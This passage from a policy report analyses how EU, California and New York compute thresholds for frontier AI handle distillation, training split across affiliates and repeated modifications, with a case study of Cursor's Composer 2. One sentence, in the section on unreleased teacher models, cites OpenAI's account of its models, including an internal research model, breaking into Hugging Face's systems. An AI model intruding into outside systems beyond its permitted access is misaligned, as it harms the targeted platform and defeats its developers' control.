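These figures don't measure the same thing. Compute depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, so a model 7.5 times smaller has not necessarily used 7.5 times less compute. Several of the figures also compare the student with its teacher, but the useful comparison for a compute threshold is with a model that reaches the student's performance without a teacher. The MiniLLM figure is based on that comparison for language models, and its 60 per cent reduction in compute is a 2.5-fold saving, not a tenfold one. The kickstarting and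 reincarnation figures are based on the same comparison, but for reinforcement-learning agents. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that predicts a student model's performance from the compute budget and how it is divided between teacher and student. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pre-training, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. The saving therefore varies even for a single method.

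They also found that a developer who wants one student and has no teacher should skip distillation and train the model in the ordinary way. Distillation is therefore inefficient for a company that would train a teacher only to stay under a threshold. It is much more efficient for a company that would have a large internal model anyway, or that will use one teacher for many students. These are mostly the frontier developers the thresholds target.

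### Two proposed remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to deal with reused models. Under the first, inheritance, a student model is covered if its teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute and whether or not the developer released the teacher. The second lowers the threshold for reused models by the assumed compute saving, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Only the second would cover a student whose teacher is below the usual threshold.

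The lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP is right only if distillation cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of ten. If the true saving is 2.5 times, a student trained with just over 10^24 FLOP would be covered in the EU, while an equally capable ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 would not. If the saving is 50 times, a student trained with just under 10^24 would not be covered, even though it would match an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^25. Legislators would also have to say how much distillation triggers the lower threshold. Developers now use model-written text so widely that, without a minimum, the lower threshold could apply to nearly all of them.

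Inheritance is the better rule because it needs no estimate of the saving. Its weakness is that it depends on a model's ancestry and ignores what the model can do. A small phone model trained partly on a frontier model's answers would inherit that model's duties. The extra burden would be modest for a company like Google, which already has duties for the teacher, but overwhelming for a team of six. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that few developers would be affected, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. That count is relevant to the lower threshold but not to inheritance, which can cover a student of any size. They concede that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers using it to grow significantly.

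### What the EU counts

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that the AI Act does not address model reuse. That was not quite right, because Recital 111 includes "synthetic data generation" in cumulative compute. The recital leaves open whether this means only running the teacher or also training it. The European Commission chose the narrower meaning in Annex A.1 of its guidelines, published later in 2025:

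- Training the teacher does not count toward the student's total.
- Running the teacher to write data that stays private does count, including samples the developer throws away.
- Running it to write publicly accessible data does not count, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data.
- If the student starts from the teacher's weights, the teacher's training counts after all.

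The last rule matters because developers sometimes make a student by cutting parts out of the teacher and training what remains. In the example, a student trained from scratch has a total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, counting its own training and the 20 trillion tokens of private data. If the developer had made the student by cutting down the teacher, the total would be 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Both totals are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

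The exclusions matter for a smaller student. Training one with 25 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the private synthetic data adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the student well over the threshold. If the developer published that data, the total would fall to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, although the model would be identical. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, which probably makes this unattractive in most cases.

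Counting the compute used to run the teacher therefore captures heavy distillation fairly well. Suppose a teacher ten times the student's size writes all of the student's training data and the developer discards none of it. Running the teacher then takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training the student, so the student's total reaches 10^25 FLOP when its own training has used only 2.3 × 10^24. But light distillation adds a negligible amount to the total, however much the student learns from it. A billion carefully chosen tokens from the trillion-parameter teacher would add 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

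The Commission does not say how to treat a student that learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which suggests including the compute used to run the teacher. If the teacher processed all 33 trillion tokens, this would add 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission gives no reason for excluding the teacher's training. Two sensible reasons are that a company often can't find out how much compute went into somebody else's teacher, and that a teacher with many students would be counted many times. Neither applies to a teacher that a company builds for a single student. Recital 111 covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and training such a teacher seems to fit that description. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could count that training.

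Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a student model may also inherit its teacher's classification. The paragraph mentions distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundary between models, then treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. If that includes distillation, a student distilled from the company's own teacher is not a new model and shares the teacher's classification. But the annex, which deals specifically with counting compute, excludes the teacher's training, and that would be odd if the two were always one model. The annex is probably the better guide when the student has its own large pre-training run, as in the example.

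A very capable student model can still count as a systemic risk in the EU, regardless of its compute. But only the compute criteria currently trigger the duty to notify, so the Commission might have to discover such a model itself.

### California's silence and New York's deleted clause

California's SB 53 does not mention distillation or synthetic data. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the count covers the original run and the developer's modifications to an earlier foundation model. A student trained from scratch is not a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's training is very probably outside the count. It is less clear whether the compute used to run the teacher is also outside, because the listed items are a minimum and a court might regard making the training data as part of training. In the example, the student's total is 6 × 10^25 even when the compute used to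 generate the synthetic data is included, which is below California's threshold of 10^26.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered some student models. Its definition of a frontier model included a model made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost above $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill had no minimum cost in the distillation clause.

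The $5 million floor corresponds to about 5 × 10^24 operations at the price Pistillo and Villalobos use, roughly $100 million per 10^26. As computing got cheaper, the floor would have exempted larger and larger student models. The Act also applied only to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so a start-up with one $6 million student model was exempt.

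The clause also had gaps. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the Act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A student as large as its teacher but trained on less data would have fallen outside this definition. A student trained by reinforcement learning, with the teacher scoring its attempts, probably would have too. A developer could also have argued that a student's capabilities were not "similar" to its teacher's.

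The March 2026 amendment removed the clause when it replaced the original article with California's definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's complaint that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was criticizing the bill as a whole, so her complaint doesn't show that she objected to covering distilled models. New York may have dropped the clause simply because it copied California's definition.

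The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave the same gap because it uses nearly the same definition as SB 53 and has no provision on distillation.

### Does the law cover a teacher that nobody outside the company uses?

In California, a company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. If it and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of using models internally and the security of unreleased weights. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's requirements as identical. From January 2027, large developers in New York must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

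The developer in the example therefore can't avoid California's law by keeping the teacher in-house, but it does avoid some duties for the product it sells. Developers must issue a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model. This developer doesn't deploy the teacher, which is a frontier model, and the student it deploys isn't one, so no report is due for either. The duty to report safety incidents also doesn't extend to the student.

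The EU's position is less certain, because most duties apply only once a company places a model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. She cites OpenAI's account of how its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role, so a model can do damage outside the company even if it is never released.

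Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or if its internal use affects the rights of people in the EU. A regulator could argue that writing the student's training data is essential, because without it the company would have no such product. The company could answer that the teacher finished its work before the product existed, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. The company's argument seems stronger if the teacher was used once and then shelved. If the teacher keeps producing data for every update of the student, the regulator has the better case, and the teacher, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would then be presumed to pose a systemic risk.

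### The example under each rule

The table assumes that the company trains the student from scratch, keeps the synthetic data private and has more than $500 million in revenue.

| Rule | Unreleased teacher, 2 × 10^26 | Released student, 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Covered only if its internal use counts as placing it on the market | Over the threshold, with a total of 6 × 10^25 |
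| California, SB 53 | Covered | Not a frontier model |
| New York, RAISE Act from January 2027 | Covered, if the company develops, deploys or operates it partly in New York | Not a frontier model |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Covered, at a compute cost of about $200 million | Covered, at about $20 million, if its capabilities are similar to the teacher's |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Covered, if the company uses it in interstate or foreign commerce | Not a frontier model |
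| Inheritance, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose | Covered | Covered |
| Tenfold lower threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose | Covered in the United States; in the EU, the question about internal use remains | Covered in both |

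## Can training be spread across affiliates, contractors or partners?

In the EU, dividing a model's training among several companies rarely keeps it below a threshold, because the rules count compute per model, including the compute used to produce any weights it started from. California's SB 53 is less clear. It places its duties on a "person", and on one plausible reading it counts only the compute that person used. Under that reading, two companies with the same owner could train a model in turn, take its total past 10^26 operations and have no duties under the law.

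### Two sister companies and one model

Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and hands the weights to company B, which has the same owner. B then trains the model further with 5 × 10^25 operations. The training took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company performed more than 10^26.

SB 53 defines the model and the developer separately. The model's compute total includes the compute used for changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and that phrase, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, does not require the same company to have built the preceding model. B's model is therefore very probably a frontier model.

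A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" at least enough computing power for that model to meet the specifications for a frontier model. It is unclear whether B meets the second condition.

Under the wide reading, A's compute counts toward B's total. The condition refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run, and B used that run when it started from A's weights. B's total is then 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes B a frontier developer. The law firm Goodwin (2025) leaves the condition about what the person used out of its summary of the definition, and B would be a frontier developer under that summary too. This is weak evidence for the wide reading, since a short client alert leaves out many things.

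On the narrow reading, each person counts only its own operations. A has 6 × 10^25 and B has 5 × 10^25, so neither is a frontier developer, even though the model is a frontier model.

The narrow reading fits the words better. Someone who buys a second-hand car has not used the petrol that the previous owner burned. The condition would also add little if it only repeated the model's total, because anyone who has trained a frontier model has by definition trained one above 10^26, and courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant. Legislators included "together with its affiliates" in the revenue test a few lines later but not in the compute test, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate.

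One reply to the second argument is that the law has to cover the compute a developer intends to use because, during training, there is no finished model to measure. On this view, the condition was written for unfinished models, not to divide up the compute of finished ones. The wide reading also avoids the odd result that a model meets the legislature's description of a frontier model but nobody has to report its safety incidents.

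But under the wide reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tuned another company's frontier model would also become a frontier developer, which is the usual drawback of cumulative accounting. The narrow reading excludes the start-up, but it also excludes B, because the compute test doesn't distinguish an unrelated company from a sister company.

The narrow reading seems somewhat more likely to prevail. Under that reading, ten affiliates could together train one model with nearly 10^27 operations while each stayed just under 10^26, and adding more companies would raise the total further.

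### Where affiliates do count

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. The only other definition in the law that uses the term is that of a *large* frontier developer, which counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold.

The revenue test counts the whole group's revenue, so a rich group can't avoid it by placing its model in a subsidiary with no sales. If B is a frontier developer and the group earns $2 billion a year, B is a large frontier developer even if its own revenue is zero. But the test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers, so the group's revenue makes no difference if the narrow reading excludes both A and B.

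The definitions do not explain "control" or set a percentage of shares that establishes it, although merger law has detailed tests for it. If two large companies each own half of a venture and neither controls it, neither is its affiliate. A new venture like this with little revenue would escape the heavier duties even after training a model with well over 10^26 operations.

Goodwin notes that the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could therefore raise the A-and-B problem without waiting for a court case.

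### What "initiated the training" adds

The phrase brings a developer under the law as soon as training begins. It also covers a company that starts training and leaves others to carry it out.

Suppose A planned the whole project, with A doing the first 6 × 10^25 operations and B doing the rest. A has then initiated the training of a frontier model, but it is covered only if it also meets the compute condition. A regulator could argue that A "intends to use" all 1.1 × 10^26 operations, some of them through B. A would reply that it intends to use only its own share. The regulator has the better argument if A's staff run both stages on the same cluster, but its case is weaker if B chose its own data and goals.

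Whether A "initiated the training of" a frontier model depends on what A intended at the start. If A finished an ordinary model with no plan for further training, and B decided a year later to improve it, A did not initiate the training of a frontier model.

A could also start a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations for itself and sell the half-trained model to B. A would be a frontier developer from the first day, because it intended to use the full amount. It is less certain whether A remains one after the sale, because "intends" is in the present tense and A no longer intends to use that amount.

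### Contractors, joint ventures and partners

A company that rents chips from a cloud provider uses computing power even though it doesn't own the machines. The same reasoning should apply to contractors. If A pays an outside firm to carry out the second stage to A's instructions, A has used that firm's 5 × 10^25 operations as well as its own 6 × 10^25. A's total would be the same if it split the second stage among ten contractors. A contractor that performed more than 10^26 operations might also be a frontier developer, since SB 53's definition has no exception for work done for a client.

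A joint venture that trains the whole model itself has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier developer. If its two parents instead each train one stage and give the resulting model to the venture to sell, the analysis is the same as for sister companies, except that two parents working to a common plan look more like joint users of all the compute.

The narrow reading best suits an independent partner that takes A's model and trains it further for its own purposes. The partner had no say in A's training and may have paid nothing for it.

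Passing a model between companies creates few duties by itself. Under SB 53, giving a third party access to a frontier model mainly so that it can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. For example, a developer can send a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations to a partner for further training without publishing a transparency report. This rule is sensible for ordinary collaboration, and a frontier developer must still publish a report when it releases the finished model.

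### Who is the provider in the EU?

The AI Act's compute threshold applies to the model, and most of the duties fall on its provider. Under the definition quoted in the European Commission's guidelines, a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company can therefore be the provider of a model it did not train.

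Paragraph 51 of the guidelines applies this to several arrangements:

- If A has B develop a model on its behalf and A places it on the market, A is the provider.
- If A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that C runs, A is still the provider.
- If a consortium has its members or others develop a model for it, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

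The Commission decides each case on its facts. In the consortium example, it is unclear who has to notify the Commission, but the model's total compute is clear. If twenty laboratories each contribute 10^24 FLOP to training the same weights, the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold.

The result is much the same if the A-and-B example is scaled down to a tenth of the size. A uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP and B adds 5 × 10^24. If B works on A's behalf, its training counts as part of the lifecycle of A's model under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, bringing the model's total to 1.1 × 10^25. If B works on its own account, it becomes a provider under the one-third rule because it has added 83 per cent of the original compute. B must also count the compute used to train the weights it started from, so its total is also 1.1 × 10^25.

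The table compares the four relationships, assuming that B carries out the second stage and that the company named as provider sells the finished model in the EU.

| B's relationship to A | California: frontier developer? | EU: provider of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | A, through its use of B's computing | A |
| Subsidiary or sister company | B on the wide reading; on the narrow reading nobody, unless A used B's share as well | A if B acts on its behalf; otherwise B |
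| Joint venture of A and another company | B on the wide reading; on the narrow reading nobody, unless the companies jointly used the whole amount | Usually the coordinator, or the venture itself |
| Independent partner | B on the wide reading; nobody on the narrow reading | B |

Whether B acts for A or independently matters more when B adds less compute. If A trains to 9 × 10^24 and B adds 2 × 10^24 on A's behalf, the model reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and A must notify. If B adds the same amount independently, B does not become a provider, because that amount is below the one-third line.

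A corporate group would then have a reason to describe B as independent. Paragraph 60 describes downstream modifiers as distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf, but neither it nor paragraph 51 mentions common ownership. According to a footnote, control over the model's weights may be important in deciding who made a modification. Its example is fine-tuning through an online interface, where the customer chooses the data but the original company keeps the weights.

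For sister companies, the Commission would probably also look at who ordered and paid for the work. If A sells B's improved version under its own name as its next release, A has had that version developed and is its provider, whatever their contract calls B.

### When the upstream company excludes the EU

A company can also train a model abroad without offering it in the EU itself, while another company brings it to the EU market. Suppose an American firm trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and supplies it to a US customer, which builds it into a chatbot and sells the chatbot in the EU. Under paragraphs 58 and 59 of the guidelines, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market, and the American firm is its provider by default.

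The customer becomes the provider instead if the American firm has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover the model's distribution and use there, including its integration into products intended for that market. The model's total training compute is still 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the customer takes on the systemic-risk duties, even though it did not train the model and may not have the records it needs to meet them.

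The customer becomes the provider by bringing the model into the EU, and training the model further does not seem to change that. If the customer added a tenth of the original compute, it would be well below the one-third threshold for modifiers, but that threshold does not apply to becoming a provider by bringing a model into the EU.

The exclusion therefore moves the duties to another company rather than removing them, but it may weaken them in practice, because the company that knows most about the model no longer has to assess it. A firm with no interest in Europe can fairly claim that it isn't responsible for a customer that ignores its licence, but the claim is much weaker when the customer is its own subsidiary. Paragraph 59 has no special rule for affiliates, but a group can hardly argue that one of its companies has clearly excluded the EU while another sells the model there.

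The Court of Justice could hold that the Commission's guidelines interpret the Act's definition of a provider too broadly when they make the customer responsible. Under that definition, a provider develops a model or has it developed, and a customer that only builds a supplied model into a chatbot has arguably done neither. The Commission has a good reason for the rule, because it wants to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the EU complies with the Act.

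### The clause in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, dealt with corporate structure more directly. It would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable if two conditions were met. The companies had to have taken steps, when setting up their corporate structure, "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and the resulting structure had to frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or the enforcement of a court order.

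The clause was aimed at stopping a group from escaping penalties by giving the model to a subsidiary with no assets. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. Courts can already disregard a sham company's separate legal status under general law, but they do so reluctantly, and the clause would have required them to in these cases.

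It would not have added A's compute to B's. The clause applied to liability for breaking the law, and if neither A nor B was the developer of a covered model, there was no liability for a court to extend to the other.

The bill's definition of "person", which got less notice, came closer to solving the problem. It covered joint ventures, syndicates and any "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B had planned the two stages together, they could have counted as a single person that trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The bill also required the compute to cost more than $100 million, and this example would have been close to that threshold.

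B could not easily have called its work fine-tuning, which had its own threshold under SB 1047. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting an already covered model or a derivative of one, and A's model, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, was neither. B's stage was therefore more naturally part of training. But unlike SB 53, SB 1047 did not expressly add later changes to the original run, so a court would have had to infer that the two stages belonged together.

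SB 53 has that sentence but does not define "person" in its list of definitions. Together, the two bills contain most of the wording needed to cover A and B, but neither contains all of it.

### Why companies train a model in turn

Unrelated companies already train the same model in sequence, and the best-documented recent case has an ordinary commercial explanation. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes AI tools for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after users noticed references to it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the total compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

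The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model. Cursor compared candidates on their knowledge of code and their ability to predict the text of Cursor's own codebase and track a program's state, and considered how efficiently they would run. It then continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, before using reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

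The researchers also tested whether the first of these stages was worth the compute. They trained three versions of a smaller model with different amounts of continued pre-training, then gave each the same short round of fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after fine-tuning also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. This is a technical reason for training in stages, unrelated to legal rules for counting compute.

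Cursor had a business reason to offer its own model. It sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both companies' coding products, which limits its freedom to set prices, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Starting from an open model let Cursor offer its own without paying for all the pre-training. VentureBeat adds that the most capable open models with permissive licences come disproportionately from Chinese laboratories, which helps to explain why Cursor chose Moonshot.

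A third company, Fireworks AI, also took part. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot described an "authorized commercial partnership" in which Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform, which hosts reinforcement learning and inference. By the reasoning about contractors and cloud providers, the training Cursor did on that platform counts as Cursor's.

Robinson gave only shares of the compute, but these allow a rough check against the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Assuming the base model took a quarter of the total, Composer 2 exceeds the threshold if the base took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The base, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so training it takes roughly 6 × 32 billion, or 1.9 × 10^11, FLOP per token. It would reach 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP after about 13 trillion tokens, which is not unusual for a large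 model. Composer 2 is therefore quite likely to be over the EU threshold. Cursor's training is also far above the one-third line, since it took about three times as much compute as the original.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports an even larger share for the next version, stating that 85 per cent of that model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning on the same Kimi base. Advertising that figure suggests that Cursor wanted credit for its own work after the criticism over Composer 2, since a company trying to look like a minor modifier would be unlikely to do so.

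These proportions also limit how much the narrow reading of SB 53 could matter for such a model. The later company passes 10^26 by itself once the total reaches 1.33 × 10^26 if it contributes three-quarters of the compute, or 1.18 × 10^26 if it contributes 85 per cent. The two readings give different answers only for totals between 10^26 and those figures. That range is widest when several companies contribute similar amounts.

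Cursor's next partner, SpaceX, later bought it. In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to "work together" with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI unit released Grok 4.5 in July, and that the company said the model was trained alongside Cursor. Cursor was still a "soon-to-be subsidiary" at that point, as Peers put it in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. The purchase closed on 14 August.

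The stated motive was again commercial. Cursor (2026) said that joining SpaceX would give it access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips and let it build stronger models that cost less to run. The two companies had already begun training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute.

Their relationship changed from partners to affiliates during this work. The change doesn't affect SB 53's compute test, which doesn't depend on affiliation, but it does mean that SpaceX's revenue counts in the test for a large frontier developer. A law that counted affiliates' compute together would have to specify the date for determining ownership. If ownership were determined only at the start of training, the compute of a partner that the developer bought a month later would not be counted.

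## Can a series of small modifications or releases add up without being counted?

In the EU, small modifications can add up without being counted if a company other than the model's original developer makes them and the Commission counts the compute for each one separately. The Commission's guidelines don't make clear whether it does. This gap doesn't help the original developer, because its own later training counts towards the same model however many releases it makes.

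### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for this, in paragraph 63 of the guidelines, is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

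The threshold is set relative to the original model's training compute because the compute for a modification grows with the size of the model. Training on an extra trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and 6 × 10^24 for one with a trillion. The Commission wanted the rule to treat small and large models alike. In effect, a modifier can train on up to a third as many tokens as the original developer did without crossing the threshold.

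A modifier that exceeds the threshold takes on duties that depend on the original model. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the full evaluations and risk assessments. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

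In July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to meet the compute threshold. Less than a year later, Cursor modified Kimi K2.5 using about three times the original model's training compute, which is about nine times the threshold.

A modifier can apply the rule only if it knows how much compute the original model took to train, and many developers don't publish that. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) when the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP) when it isn't.

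These fallback lines are usually much stricter. A company modifying a 10^27 FLOP model could add 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP if it knew the original figure, but only a hundredth of that if it didn't. Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate the original figure, and the Commission accepts a 30 per cent margin of error. If the true figure is 3 × 10^25, acceptable estimates run from about 2.3 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^25, so the one-third line could fall between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25.

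The rule may also leave out much of the compute in reinforcement learning, because the Commission uses a narrower count, limited to direct parameter updates, when the original is not a systemic-risk model. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning on a model that took 8 × 10^24, with four-fifths of it spent generating the model's attempts at tasks. If the attempts don't count, the company has added 8 × 10^23, a tenth of the original compute, and isn't a provider. If they do count, it has added half the original compute, and the model's total is 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission uses a wider, cumulative count to assess whether a model is a systemic risk, but that count matters to the modifier only once it is a provider, and the narrow count may decide whether it is one.

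### The combined test in the draft

The Commission had considered a stricter approach. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, a working document from April 2025, used fixed lines for everyone. A modifier would have become a provider after adding about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the threshold then proposed for general-purpose models. It would have taken on the systemic-risk duties in either of two cases:

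- The original was a systemic-risk model and the modifier added more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The original was not, but its compute and the modifier's together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it.

The final section on modifiers omits the second test, on combined compute, and keeps only part of its effect. A modifier that adds more than a third of the original model's compute becomes a provider and must include the compute behind the weights it started from, so its total can exceed 10^25. A modifier that adds less does not have to include that earlier compute. If the original model took just under 10^25 and another company adds just under a third, the finished model's total is almost 1.33 × 10^25 and nobody has to notify the Commission.

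The AI Office had written the test for this case. It reasoned that the original provider would not have assessed the systemic risks of a model below the threshold, so if the modifier didn't assess them either, nobody would. The guidelines don't explain why the test was dropped. One plausible reason is that it could be very harsh near the threshold. A company that added 1 per cent more compute to a model trained with 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP would have taken on all the duties of a frontier developer.

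The draft test would also have caught a series of small steps. Suppose a company starts from a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 1.5 × 10^24 three times. The totals are 7.5 × 10^24, 9 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25, so the third step would trigger the test. Under the final rule, each step is a quarter of the original compute, so the company becomes a provider only if the Commission adds the steps together.

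### Does the Commission add the steps together?

The guidelines do not specify what happens when one modifier's changes, made over time, together exceed the one-third threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identified this gap two months after the guidelines came out.

Suppose a modifier adds 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP at a time to the model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold for becoming a provider is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission counts each step separately, the modifier still isn't a provider after five steps, when it has added 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, one and a half times the original compute. If the Commission adds the steps together, the modifier becomes a provider at the second step, which brings its total to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. From then on it is training its own model, and the threshold doesn't reset for the next step.

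Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total of the compute they use, because the Commission puts so much weight on a model's whole lifecycle and on cumulative compute. That advice is sound, but the guidelines don't have to be read as adding successive modifications together. Paragraph 63 refers to "the modification" in the singular, and the broad idea of a lifecycle covers only training by the provider or on its behalf. A company facing a fine could also argue that the guidelines gave it no warning that its modifications would be added together.

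The argument for adding the steps together is still stronger. The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and two steps of 0.9 × 10^25 can change it as much as one step of 1.8 × 10^25. The Commission's argument about foresight also applies more strongly to a series, because an original provider might reasonably allow for one modest modification in its risk assessment, but hardly for five in a row.

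Adding up the compute used by unrelated modifiers would be much harder to justify. If one company adds 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company later adds the same amount, the second has done no more than the first and may know nothing about the earlier training. Modified models are also very numerous. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024.

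Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider is responsible for a modification that falls below the threshold, although the Act doesn't require a modifier to tell the provider about the change. The firm suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. It also suggests that a company that sells the modified model under its own name becomes the provider. That reading would cover most commercial products, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant.

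### A third of what?

Paragraph 63 measures the modification against the compute of "the original model". That phrase is clear when there is only one modification, but in a series it could mean either the model the first developer released or the version just before the latest modification.

The difference grows quickly. The table assumes that the Commission counts each step separately and that each adds exactly a third, which does not trigger a rule requiring *more* than a third. The figures are multiples of the original compute.

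| Steps | Each a third of the original | Each a third of the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 17.8 |

If the denominator stays fixed at the original model's compute, each step adds a third of that amount, and the total after *n* steps is 1 + *n*/3 times the original. If the denominator is updated to include earlier steps, each step multiplies the total by 4/3. For the 3 × 10^25 model, five steps lead to 8 × 10^25 in the first case and about 1.26 × 10^26 in the second.

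"Original" most naturally means the first developer's model, which gives the slower growth. But recital 97 of the Act refers to modifying models "into new models", so a modifier could argue that each new version is the original for the next.

If the Commission adds the steps together, the choice of denominator still matters, but less. After two steps of 0.6 × 10^25, the modifier has added 1.2 × 10^25. That is more than a third of the first model's 3 × 10^25, so the modifier becomes a provider at the second step. If the denominator is instead the 3.6 × 10^25 behind the version it has just modified, the total is exactly a third, and the modifier becomes a provider only at the third step.

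### Fixed lines and undefined ones in California

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used a fixed threshold. Under the June 2024 version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model. That is 30 per cent of the compute of a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's threshold of one third, but only 3 per cent for a model trained with 10^27. California's threshold would have become stricter relative to the original model's compute as models grew, whereas the EU's rises with that compute.

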